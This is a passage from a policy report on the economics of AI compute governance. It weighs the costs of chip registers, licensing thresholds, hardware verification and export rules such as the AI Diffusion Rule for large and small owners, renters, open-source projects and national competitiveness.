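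Both parts of this arrangement already exist. Escrow companies hold software code for customers in case the supplier goes out of business, and key splitting dates from the 1970s. If a custodian employed five people at $240,000 each and spent another $1 million on security, it would cost $2.2 million a year, or $44,000 for each of 50 companies. That would add about two-thirds to BIS's estimate of the filing cost. The key holders would also have to practise, because a halt might begin at night or on a holiday. Finding a custodian that rival countries all trust would be harder.

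*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could read everything going into and out of the chip. The second processors would combine their records across the cluster and sign a statement, for example that a training run had stayed below a set number of operations. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the model, the data or the exact number of operations. If somebody tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the keys needed to sign statements.

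The authors are confident that some version is feasible but expect a highly secure one to take several years. Early versions could put the second processor in a server's network equipment and rely on locks, seals and cameras. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include a similar device among six ways of checking what large clusters do. They think companies could fit some versions to existing chips, but expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, though how well these work would depend on how many employees knew the secret and how loyal they were.

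Any price for the enclosures is a guess. If they added 5 percent to the cost of a $30,000 chip, the owner of 100,000 chips would pay an extra $150 million, more than it would lose from a month's delay. A government might think that worthwhile if it wanted to check training runs without seeing the models. It would have little reason to require enclosures for a basic register, because a company can report how many chips it has at an address without revealing what it uses them for.

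## Do smaller developers and universities bear more of the cost?

Some of the work of registering is the same for a cluster of any size. Someone has to read the rule, determine how to measure capacity, collect the records and answer the government's questions. A large owner can spread the cost of this work over many more chips.

For three owners, the table uses the earlier estimate of $67,000 a year for BIS's quarterly reports and assumes each installed chip costs $40,000. The last column shows how much each owner would have to add to its hourly rental price to recover the $67,000 if customers rented every chip 70 percent of the time.

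| Chips owned | Price of the hardware | $67,000 as a share of that price | Increase in hourly rent per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $4 billion | 0.002% | $0.0001 |
| 750 | $30 million | 0.2% | $0.015 |
| 16 | $640,000 | 10% | $0.68 |

Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* lists a rental price of $2.65 an hour on 17 November 2026. The owner of 750 chips could absorb an extra 1.5 cents per chip per hour, but the owner of 16 would have to charge about 25 percent more than its competitors.

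A university research group might own about sixteen chips, which fill two servers. The group would probably not need 333 hours for the paperwork, since it would have little to report about training plans or site security. If a short form took eight hours, it would cost $1,600, or 0.25 percent of the hardware's price. That percentage is still over 100 times the large owner's, but few groups would give up a cluster because of it.

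### What a threshold does for small owners

A threshold can exempt small owners from filing even the short form. Under BIS's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, an owner of either 16 or 750 H100s would have filed nothing, which is why BIS could conclude that the rule would have little effect on small entities. Universities would have been exempt only if their clusters were below the threshold, because the proposal defined a "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions, research centres and any other organised group.

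That protection shrinks as chips improve, because BIS fixed the threshold at 10^20 operations per second. BIS counted capacity "without sparsity", meaning without a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Nvidia advertises the H100's speed with the shortcut, and the figures are half as high without it (Nvidia, 2024). Nvidia gives training speeds for its current chip, the Rubin GPU, without the shortcut, so they can be compared with the halved H100 figures.

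| Length of the numbers | H100s needed to reach the threshold | Rubin GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 bits | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| 4 bits | No 4-bit speed listed | 2,900 |

BIS did not specify a number length, but it referred to a cluster's theoretical maximum for AI training. Nvidia lists a 4-bit training speed for the Rubin, so a cautious lawyer would use the bottom row. A cluster of 2,900 Rubin GPUs fits in about 40 racks and needs roughly 7 megawatts.

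The cluster's owner would still not be small. If each chip cost $100,000 installed, the cluster would cost $290 million, and $67,000 would be 0.02 percent of that. But the threshold would now apply to some owners that BIS did not have in mind. Nvidia is helping the Japanese company Noetra build a national facility with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would exceed 10^20 operations per second at any of the three number lengths. An American university consortium with a similar machine would have had to file.

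The 8-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chip rose almost ninefold in about four years. If it kept rising at that rate, 650 chips would reach the threshold in 2030, and about 70, which could fit in a single rack, would reach it in 2034.

Setting a threshold in total processing performance (TPP) settles the argument over number length, but as chips get faster, fewer of them are needed to reach it. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. A Rubin GPU has a TPP of about 140,000, so 86 Rubins exceed the threshold, compared with 759 H100s. A foreign data centre with two racks of Rubins can now need a licence if it rents them to Chinese companies.

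A government could prevent this by raising the threshold every year as new chips get faster. It may not want to, since a threshold low enough to catch evasion could be much lower than one chosen to spare small owners.

### Why some owners would stop just below the line

A threshold also gives a growing company a reason to stop growing. Suppose reporting starts at 750 chips and costs $67,000 a year, and each extra chip earns its owner $4,000 a year after all other costs. A company with 749 chips would need to add about 17 more to cover the cost of reporting. If it wanted only ten more, it would do better to stay at 749.

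That is a small distortion. A company that wanted 1,000 chips would buy them and file. At a threshold of 50,000 chips, the same 17 chips would be about 0.03% of the order.

A licence would discourage growth more. If crossing the threshold also delayed all 750 chips by a month, at a cost of $1,000 per chip, the owner would lose another $750,000. Spread over five years, that is $150,000 a year, and the owner would need about 38 more chips to earn it back. Fear of later rules could discourage growth further, and counting filing hours would not capture that effect. A company might also connect two halves of its site with links slower than the 300 gigabits per second in BIS's definition, so that neither half counted as a large cluster. The site would then be worse for training, and its entry in the register would be incomplete.

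### Costs for those who rent

Most start-ups and many university researchers rent their chips, so rules that apply only to chip owners could still affect them through customer checks, higher prices and longer waits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Commerce Department expected each check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, called these estimates far too low, citing a survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each customer review.

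The bank figures are probably too high for a cloud provider, because banks must satisfy detailed money-laundering laws and the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews. But 20 minutes is not long enough to trace the owners of a foreign business. Two hours at $200 an hour, the assumption used earlier for data centres under the November 2026 rule, would cost $400.

That cost would add the largest percentage to small customers' bills. A student team that rents eight H100s for a week at Spheron's price pays about $3,560. A $39 check would add 1 percent to that bill and a $400 check would add 11 percent, while a $4,500 review would cost more than the rental itself. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a year pays $23 million, so the $4,500 review would add 0.02 percent. A provider that had to spend $400 on each new customer might reasonably refuse customers who wanted to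 spend less than a few thousand dollars.

Delays could be worse than fees for small developers. A start-up with enough money for a year can't easily spend a month proving who owns the company. Universities have an advantage because a provider can check the university once and then let hundreds of researchers work through the university's account. Independent researchers and new companies don't have an institution to vouch for them.

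Domestic customers might also face identity checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them. It also complained that the proposed definition of cloud services was vague enough to include blogging platforms, which aren't used for training large models.

Small providers would face the fixed-cost problem themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* reports that BIS expected the rule to affect about 25 core providers directly, but put the upper limit at almost 2,000 companies that resell services. The law firm Miller & Chevalier warned that small resellers might struggle to run their own identification programmes and suggested they make agreements with their suppliers. A reseller could save money this way but might have to show its customer list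 to a large cloud company that competes with it.

Opponents also doubted that the checks would work. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but expected the measures to be ineffective. The Coalition cited a presidential advisory committee that had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Their argument is strong for hackers, who need one cheap server and can rent it under a false name, but much weaker for a developer that needs thousands of chips for months, because the provider will want to know who will pay.

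A government preparing for a halt could therefore limit the checks to large rentals. If the checks started at 1,000 chips, the student team would never face them. The Coalition also usefully suggested letting providers rely on a customer's own statement about the AI models it trains. A customer could lie, but an honest small customer would need only a few minutes to comply.

Licensing delays could raise rental prices even if nobody checked renters. Suppose delays kept 2 percent of chips off the market, and renters cut their use by half a percent for every 1 percent increase in price. Prices would then rise by about 4 percent, and a start-up that spent $1 million a year on rent would pay $40,000 more for the same work. Much of that extra money would go to the owners of chips already running, so large cloud companies might lose little from slow licensing or even profit from it.

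### The open-source objection

The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, accepts in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that the government would benefit from knowing more about the AI industry. But it says that computing power is a poor measure of risk, and that BIS's requirements could weigh too heavily on open-source projects, whose members develop a model together and publish it for anyone to use. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed each model's weights. A project with informal contributors in several countries may have no clear answer and nobody responsible for filling in the form.

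The objection is a fair criticism of questions about weights, but it is much weaker against a register of clusters. A cluster is a set of machines in a building, and somebody bought them and pays for the electricity. Volunteers who train a model on borrowed or rented chips can leave registration to the owner.

Few informal projects could have reached BIS's threshold for training runs either. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $186 million at Spheron's price. With 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed, the run would still cost $93 million. Companies such as Meta have spent that much and published the resulting weights, but unlike informal projects, they have identifiable owners, lawyers and business addresses.

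Biology is an exception. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and BIS planned a separate survey for these models. A run of that size costs a thousandth as much, or about $186,000 at 16 bits, which a university laboratory or a volunteer project with a grant could afford. If filing took 333 hours, it would add more than a third to the cost. The Center's concern applies best to low thresholds like this one.

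The Center would prefer thresholds based on what a model can do. Those might identify dangerous models better, but a developer would have to test its model before it knew whether it had to report, and testing also has fixed costs. An inspector could not use test results to locate the chips. Some volunteers train models over the internet on computers in many places, with connections far too slow for the computers to count as a cluster under BIS's rule. The rule would have cost these volunteers nothing, and a register based on it would not have included them.

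### Evidence from European privacy law

No cluster register has run long enough to show how it affects competition, but economists have studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which imposes a much broader set of duties. The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

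*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018 for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The researchers visited each site repeatedly through a connection that made them look like a French user. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among suppliers, a measure of how far a few companies dominate, rose by 17 percent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained the most relative to the others.

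The effect didn't last in the market as a whole. By the end of 2018, websites had as many suppliers as before, although Johnson and colleagues found that the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. They suggest that websites came to expect less enforcement. If so, a chip rule that officials actually enforced might favour large companies for longer.

In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Sites with audiences outside the EU cut their connections to suppliers too, even though the law did not bind them.

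The most dramatic numbers come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out more than a third of available apps and reduced the arrival of new ones by 47.2 percent.

In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) dispute the cause of the decline. Google had begun a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's app store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Europe provided less than 18 percent of the Google store's revenue. These are strong reasons not to blame the whole decline on the law.

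The study's survey of 650 German developers is stronger evidence, because Google's purge can't account for apps that developers said they had withdrawn themselves. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may have missed those the law hurt most.

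Small companies also seem to have lost more profit. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that the law reduced profits by 8 percent on average for companies operating in the EU, and by almost twice that for small technology companies. Johnson's review, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), found that most of the research reported harm to companies. He also warned that researchers struggle to find companies unaffected by the law to use as a fair comparison.

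A chip register with a high threshold should affect competition far less than the privacy law did, so these percentages should not be used to forecast its effect. The privacy law applied to very small businesses as well as large ones, and it limited the use of data that many of them earned their money from. The register would apply to a few dozen owners and would not limit what they did with their chips.

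The websites' choice of suppliers is more relevant. They didn't have to drop small suppliers, but well-known ones seemed safer when a mistake could lead to a fine. A chip seller under the November 2026 rule has a similar incentive. It can sell 1,000 chips to a large cloud company whose records it already has, or spend weeks checking a new data centre and still risk a penalty. When chips are scarce, the seller loses nothing by choosing the large company. The privacy studies are therefore a better warning about customer checks and licences than about registration.

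### Do large laboratories want licensing to keep rivals out?

Large companies may support rules because the rules could favour them, and some have supported licensing. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, but that the rules should not slow small start-ups or open-source projects. Later that month Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models, which would run in licensed data centres. Microsoft sells data-centre capacity, so it could have gained customers if developers had to use licensed sites.

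Large companies have been less enthusiastic about some of the rules that governments drafted. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, saying it preferred federal rules. The bill would have required safety plans, but no licence, for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its competitor Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. CCIA, on behalf of large technology companies, asked BIS to require fewer reports on clusters. None of these positions was about a chip registry, and they don't look like a united campaign for barriers to entry.

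A register would be a poor barrier to rivals because filing costs little compared with a large cluster. A licence could keep them out more effectively if officials were slow to approve finished clusters. An established company could use its other clusters while it waited, but a new company might have none.

The details a company lobbies for are better evidence of its motive than its general support for licensing. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would ask for an exemption for existing clusters, so that only newcomers had to wait. It would also benefit from vague criteria, since officials may find it easier to trust a company they already know. A company worried mainly about safety should accept licensing of its own clusters from the first day and let outsiders inspect them. It should also keep supporting the rule if it falls behind its competitors and no longer has a lead to protect.

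Even this evidence could be misleading, because a company's managers can sincerely fear AI and also notice that a licence would help their sales. Legislators can remove much of the commercial advantage without knowing the managers' motives, by requiring existing and new clusters to meet the same published criteria by the same date and by letting a new cluster run if officials miss their deadline.

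## Would a country that registers and licenses first lose ground to others?

Rules that favour one company over another at home could also favour one country over another. Opponents of chip rules often treat three claims as one: that domestic developers would slow down, that companies would build their data centres abroad, and that foreign customers would buy other countries' chips. But a measure that causes one of these losses may not cause the others. For example, requiring American cluster owners to file reports would give a buyer in Brazil no reason to change chip suppliers.

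### Would domestic developers slow down?

A rule can slow developers enough for a rival abroad to catch up only if it takes a lot of money, staff or working chips away from training. Filing costs too little to do that. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. If each spent $67,000 a year on the quarterly reports BIS proposed in 2024, the total would be $268,000, about what the four invest every 12 seconds. The pessimistic estimate, in which 50 companies each need ten times the hours, comes to $33 million, or about 24 minutes of the four companies' investment.

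Delay is a larger risk than filing costs. Suppose 60 percent of the $725 billion, or $435 billion, pays for chips and the equipment around them. Under the earlier licensing assumptions, this hardware loses about 2.5 percent of its price each month it sits idle. If licensing delayed a tenth of it by a month, the companies would lose about $1.1 billion, more than 30 times the pessimistic estimate of filing costs.

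Estimating how much of a technological lead a country would lose to a delay is harder. In January 2025 American officials believed the country was six to 18 months ahead of rivals such as China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips*. If every new American cluster opened a month late, that lead would shrink by at most a month in total, because next year's clusters would also be one month late, not two. The loss would probably be less than a month, since developers can usually keep working on the clusters they already have. It would be much larger if the wait for a license grew longer every year.

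Only a licence to operate a domestic cluster, whether issued on paper or checked by the chip, seems likely to slow developers much. Most of the harm would come from officials deciding only after the cluster was ready.

### Would companies build their data centres abroad?

A company would move a data centre abroad to avoid a rule only if the move freed it from the rule and the disadvantages of the foreign site were smaller than the burden of complying.

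Access to power usually affects where companies build data centres more than regulation does. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, wrote that infrastructure such as power and bandwidth drives decisions about location. He was attacking an export rule, so he had no reason to play down the effect of regulation. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly expects cloud companies to favour places with cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous financial incentives.

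A 140-megawatt site for 100,000 H100s, running at 70 percent of full power, uses about 860 million kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity were one cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper at a foreign site, the owner would save about $8.6 million a year, almost 130 times the estimated cost of filing. Land and permits can matter even more than electricity prices, because a new site in a crowded area may wait years for a grid connection.

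A slow licence could change the comparison. If it left the finished cluster idle for a month, the $100 million loss, spread over five years, would equal paying an extra 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company might well choose another country to avoid that, especially if it couldn't predict when the decision would come.

Strict rules have already affected where companies build data centres. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Chinese companies could not buy the chips but could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries, and developers built data centres there to serve them. Some of the imported chips probably went on to China too. This is good evidence that a ban can move data centres, but much weaker evidence about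 a reporting duty, which would still let a company use its chips at home.

An American company wouldn't escape regulation by moving abroad. Chips it sent overseas would be exports, which need a licence for many destinations. Congress could also make American companies register the chips they own in other countries. A foreign company choosing between Texas and Norway has more freedom, because it may have no other connection to the United States.

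The United States worried about losing data centres before it had any register. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant partly to stop the most advanced AI work from moving offshore, as battery production had. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies with permission to exceed the national limits would have had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and a group of close allies.

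### Would foreign customers buy other countries' chips?

Foreign customers would have a reason to switch if a rule made American chips slower to arrive, more expensive or less trustworthy, but they could switch only if another seller had enough suitable chips. A register of chips inside the United States would not affect foreign customers, but export licences, caps and compulsory tracking could.

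The AI Diffusion Rule is the main case because it combined licences with caps. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with large exceptions. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed 18 close allies that faced no restrictions. In most other countries, ordinary buyers shared a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips, but each buyer could receive about 1,700 without a licence, and those did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and a company that met strict security standards could buy far more.

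The rule stated these limits in TPP. The table converts them into H100s and Rubin GPUs.

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | H100s | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deliveries to one buyer without a licence | 1,700 | 190 |
| Cap for most countries | 50,000 | 5,600 |
| Cap for a country with a government agreement | 100,000 | 11,300 |
| Purchases by one approved national company over two years | 320,000 | 36,000 |

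In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) correctly warned that the limits would quickly go out of date, since some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years. The facility that Noetra is building in Japan, with 27,500 Rubins, would use up almost five national caps in a country without Japan's exemption.

The association also objected that India and Luxembourg had the same cap, which works out to one H100 for every 29,000 Indians or every 14 Luxembourgers. It feared that one large cloud company could use up a country's allowance and shut out competitors, and that companies would apply early for more chips than they needed. It expected frustrated customers to turn to foreign suppliers, and cited the overseas growth of Alibaba and Huawei. These are strong objections to a cap, but most of them don't apply to a register, which lets a country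 buy as many chips as it likes.

### The forecasts of lost sales

Glueck made the most dramatic forecast. Ten days before the rule was published, he wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. His only support for the 80 percent figure was a link to a newspaper article.

If he meant all sales, the 80 percent figure was almost certainly wrong. Nvidia billed about 47 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to customers in the United States, who could still buy chips for use there. If he meant only foreign sales, the figure still looks far too high, because the 18 allies had no cap and large cloud companies could apply for permission to expand in other countries.

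Other forecasts were more cautious or had no number. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told TechTarget that the rule was guaranteed to hurt chip companies financially. Nvidia publicly called the rule misguided but did not explicitly say in its filing to investors that sales would fall, according to Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales*. The filing still contained an implied warning, and Nvidia may not have known how large the effect would be.

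The AI industry was divided over the rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported it and asked the government to strengthen it. Microsoft's president said his company could comply fully and still meet its customers' needs. Both companies had interests of their own, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Microsoft was large enough to qualify for trusted status.

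Independent writers also disagreed. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued that the rule would make the United States lose its lead. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argued that the answer depended on timing. If AI soon determines which countries are most powerful, keeping chips from rivals may be worth some lost sales, but if its economic effects take much longer, foreign competitors have time to use those sales to build up their own industries.

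### What an unenforced rule can teach

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies four months, until 15 May 2025, to study the rule and comment before they had to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement did not estimate the size of any of these harms. It also came from a new administration that was rejecting its predecessor's AI policy, so it is better evidence of the government's priorities than of what the rule would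 have done.

BIS formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced the remote-access rule and new export licences for five countries. The government seems to have been divided over the replacement too. BIS described it as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

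No country ever reached a cap under the Diffusion Rule, so nobody can measure how many customers would have left. Sales after May 2025 don't show this either, because the limits were gone by then. But some of the rule's effects didn't depend on enforcement. Shares in GDS Holdings, a Chinese data-centre developer, fell more than 18 percent on the day of the announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Investors evidently believed the rule could hurt a company close to the rule's target, though that doesn't show how American sales would have changed.

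The diplomatic harm could also begin at once. The favoured group of 18 countries leaves out 19 NATO members, more than half of the alliance, including Poland and Czechia. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained about this, though it put the number at more than 20. A government could resent being left out even if none of its companies had lost an order. A foreign customer planning a data centre for the next ten years could conclude that the terms of American supply might change with each president.

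### Would foreign rivals advertise untracked chips?

A company that sells untracked chips could present American tracking as a reason to switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers might turn to suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel because they seem more neutral, even if their chips are no better. It compares this with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they fear American control through its software.

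The F-35 comparison shows that even close allies can care about hidden controls. But a country that rejects the F-35 can buy a capable European fighter, while no European company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best AI chips in comparable quantities. Israeli chip designers may also be subject to American rules. Holland & Knight says that under the November 2026 rule, factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips for designers based in Israel unless BIS has already approved the designer.

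China is the more serious competitor. Critics of the Diffusion Rule argued that red tape would let Chinese companies dominate the world market for AI. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting their argument, compared the rule to US restrictions on drone exports, which arguably led to the spread of Chinese drones around the world. But advanced AI chips are much harder to produce than the cheap drones that Chinese factories could make in huge numbers.

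The best public figures on Chinese supply are already old. Jeffery Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If every chip had been as good as an H100, the total would have equaled the Diffusion Rule's caps for four countries, and China wanted to keep most of the chips for domestic use. Huawei has probably increased its output since. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* noted severe global shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

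Quality is a second obstacle. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 and roughly a seventeenth of the speed of its Rubin. Huawei can make up some of the difference by connecting more chips, but the customer then needs more electricity. The customer may also have to rewrite software made for Nvidia's products. Someone who wants only to run finished models could accept these drawbacks more easily than someone training a leading model.

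The Council on Foreign Relations still expects Chinese companies to build data centres overseas with Chinese chips. It points out that if the United States sells more chips to China, Chinese buyers will need fewer of Huawei's, leaving more for export. An American policy meant to protect chip sales in China could therefore create competition in other countries.

Buyers of Chinese chips face political risks too. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models. A seller's assurance also doesn't guarantee that a Chinese chip is free of hidden controls. For now, Chinese sellers probably benefit from advertising their chips as "untracked" but have too few good ones to take much of Nvidia's business. That could change within a few years, and a tracking law may last longer than Nvidia's lead.

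### How verification could help exports

Tracking could also increase exports if it gave officials enough confidence to approve sales they would otherwise delay or refuse. CSIS suggests a voluntary scheme in which companies that agree to checks get American technology under simpler conditions.

The Diffusion Rule offered a version of that bargain. An approved national company could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the 50,000 that all ordinary buyers in its country would have had to share. The White House also claimed that exempting small orders would speed up low-risk shipments. The rule never applied, so nobody knows how many companies would have accepted its security standards or how quickly BIS would have approved those that did. Glueck thought the standards were unsuitable for ordinary commercial data centres, because the government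 had designed them for its own sensitive data.

A data centre that spent $16,000 installing location software might save millions of dollars if it could then skip a review of several weeks for 10,000 chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS already accepts reports in place of a licence for American-owned data centres in five countries, though that exemption depends on ownership rather than a technical check.

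Better tracking will speed up exports only if officials are willing to use it to ease licensing. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to deny more licences under the Chip Security Act, presumably because officials would find more problems. If Congress wants verification to help exporters, it could set a deadline for licensing decisions on verified shipments or exempt those shipments from licensing.

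Nvidia's own tracking requirement for neoclouds suggests that it doesn't expect tracking to drive most of them away. The company may have preferred its own system to one imposed by law, and many customers had no equally good alternative supplier. Still, the requirement is at least some evidence against the forecast that buyers would reject any chip with location software.

If a register made smuggling harder, it would also leave Chinese developers with fewer chips, and the United States might keep more of its lead. Convergence Analysis expected a register to weaken Chinese competitors for this reason. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, weakened to comply with export rules, have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

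A shared standard among allies would remove much of the disadvantage of acting first. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together supply most of the essential chips, memory and manufacturing equipment. If all five required the same records, a buyer could not avoid the requirement by choosing a different allied supplier. A cloud company operating in several of these countries could also file one form instead of a separate one for each.

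Getting agreement would take work, because allies would worry about American power and surveillance, as Convergence Analysis warned. They might accept a register more readily if they ran their own parts of it and could see American records on the same terms.

### What China requires of its own data centres

Chinese operators already have some duties similar to those a register would impose, which weakens the argument that a register would put Americans at a disadvantage. A company that sells data-centre services in China needs a telecommunications licence, and a project normally has to pass an energy review before construction if it is expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run about 400 H100s continuously at full power. A Chinese data centre far below BIS's 2024 threshold may therefore already need official permission.

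Neither procedure is a chip registry, and no published Chinese rule is known to require operators to report where each AI chip is. But the Chinese government already knows who runs commercial data centres and how much energy large projects expect to use, so it may be able to add a list of chips more easily than the United States could. Filing quarterly reports would hardly burden an American operator more than getting the required permissions burdens its Chinese competitors, though waiting for a slow American licence could.

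China has objected to tracking by a foreign government. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. American experts had reportedly claimed that such chips could be located or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips contained any backdoor. CSIS expects Beijing to use even limited tracking rules as an argument for buying Chinese chips. That argument would probably work best inside China, where the government can influence what companies buy.

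### Does a register make later restrictions easier?

Convergence Analysis believes that a register alone would do little harm to innovation. For large companies, filing costs are small relative to investment, which supports this view, but nobody has tested it on a working register. The view is less well supported for a worldwide register with thousands of small owners, or for one that accidentally leaks its records to competitors.

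Critics are right that a register would make later limits easier, because a government that knows where the clusters are can restrict them more effectively. People who want to be able to enforce a halt want a register for this reason, but an investor may see it as a risk. Suppose a company believes that a register raises the chance of a halt during its cluster's life from 5 to 10 percent, and that a halt would cost it half of the $4 billion it spent. Its expected loss rises by $100 million, as much as it would lose from a month of idle chips.

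Those probabilities are invented, and a register might not raise the chance of a halt at all. The United States has limited chip exports since 2022 without a register, and a frightened government could order a halt even if it didn't know where every cluster was. It might then shut down far more sites than necessary. With a good register, it could leave smaller clusters running, which would reduce the expected loss for their owners.

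Reporting has not led steadily to restriction in recent years. BIS surveyed AI developers in January 2024 and published worldwide chip caps a year later, but it issued the caps under export law and did not need the survey to do so. President Trump then revoked the order behind the survey, and BIS never enforced the caps.

Glueck predicted the loss of 80 percent of the market, but in the same essay he called it a national security imperative to understand what the very large data centres are, who controls them and who their customers are. He wanted regulation to concentrate on those sites, which is close to the case for requiring reports only from clusters above a high threshold.

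## Which designs cost least for the readiness they provide?

Unlike Glueck, most people who have designed a register with a halt in mind want it to cover smaller sites as well as very large ones, because a developer could use smaller sites to defy a halt order. Sales records from chipmakers and short reports from the largest cluster owners would cost a few million dollars a year and give officials most of what they need to halt law-abiding companies. Catching a determined evader as well could cost hundreds of millions.

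### Four proposals made with a halt or a treaty in view

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposes a registry of large US clusters, listing each chip. Chipmakers would report large purchases, data centres would report the type and number of their chips, and owners would report large resales. Sellers would also keep a record of chip locations and, within a year, start checking those locations with timed signals.

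The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, adopted the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. It suggests in a footnote that 10^19 (5,000 to 10,000 H100s) may be more appropriate, because a cluster of that size could complete 10^26 operations in about a quarter of a year. That assumes the cluster runs at its theoretical peak. At 40 percent of the peak, the run would take more than nine months.

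Scher and Thiergart describe a chip registry for all owners and a second register for data centres that have no AI chips but could house them later. They suggest a threshold of 1 megawatt, which they equate with about 1,000 H100s (at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, it would be about 700 chips). Thousands to tens of thousands of sites use that much power. They think governments could set up either register in less than a year, assuming political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

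*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would require chip designers, factories and suppliers worldwide to report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Its inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs documents and large customers' purchase records. The registry would have no minimum quantity, and a working group of governments would decide which chips count. A separate system would track each chip from owner to owner.

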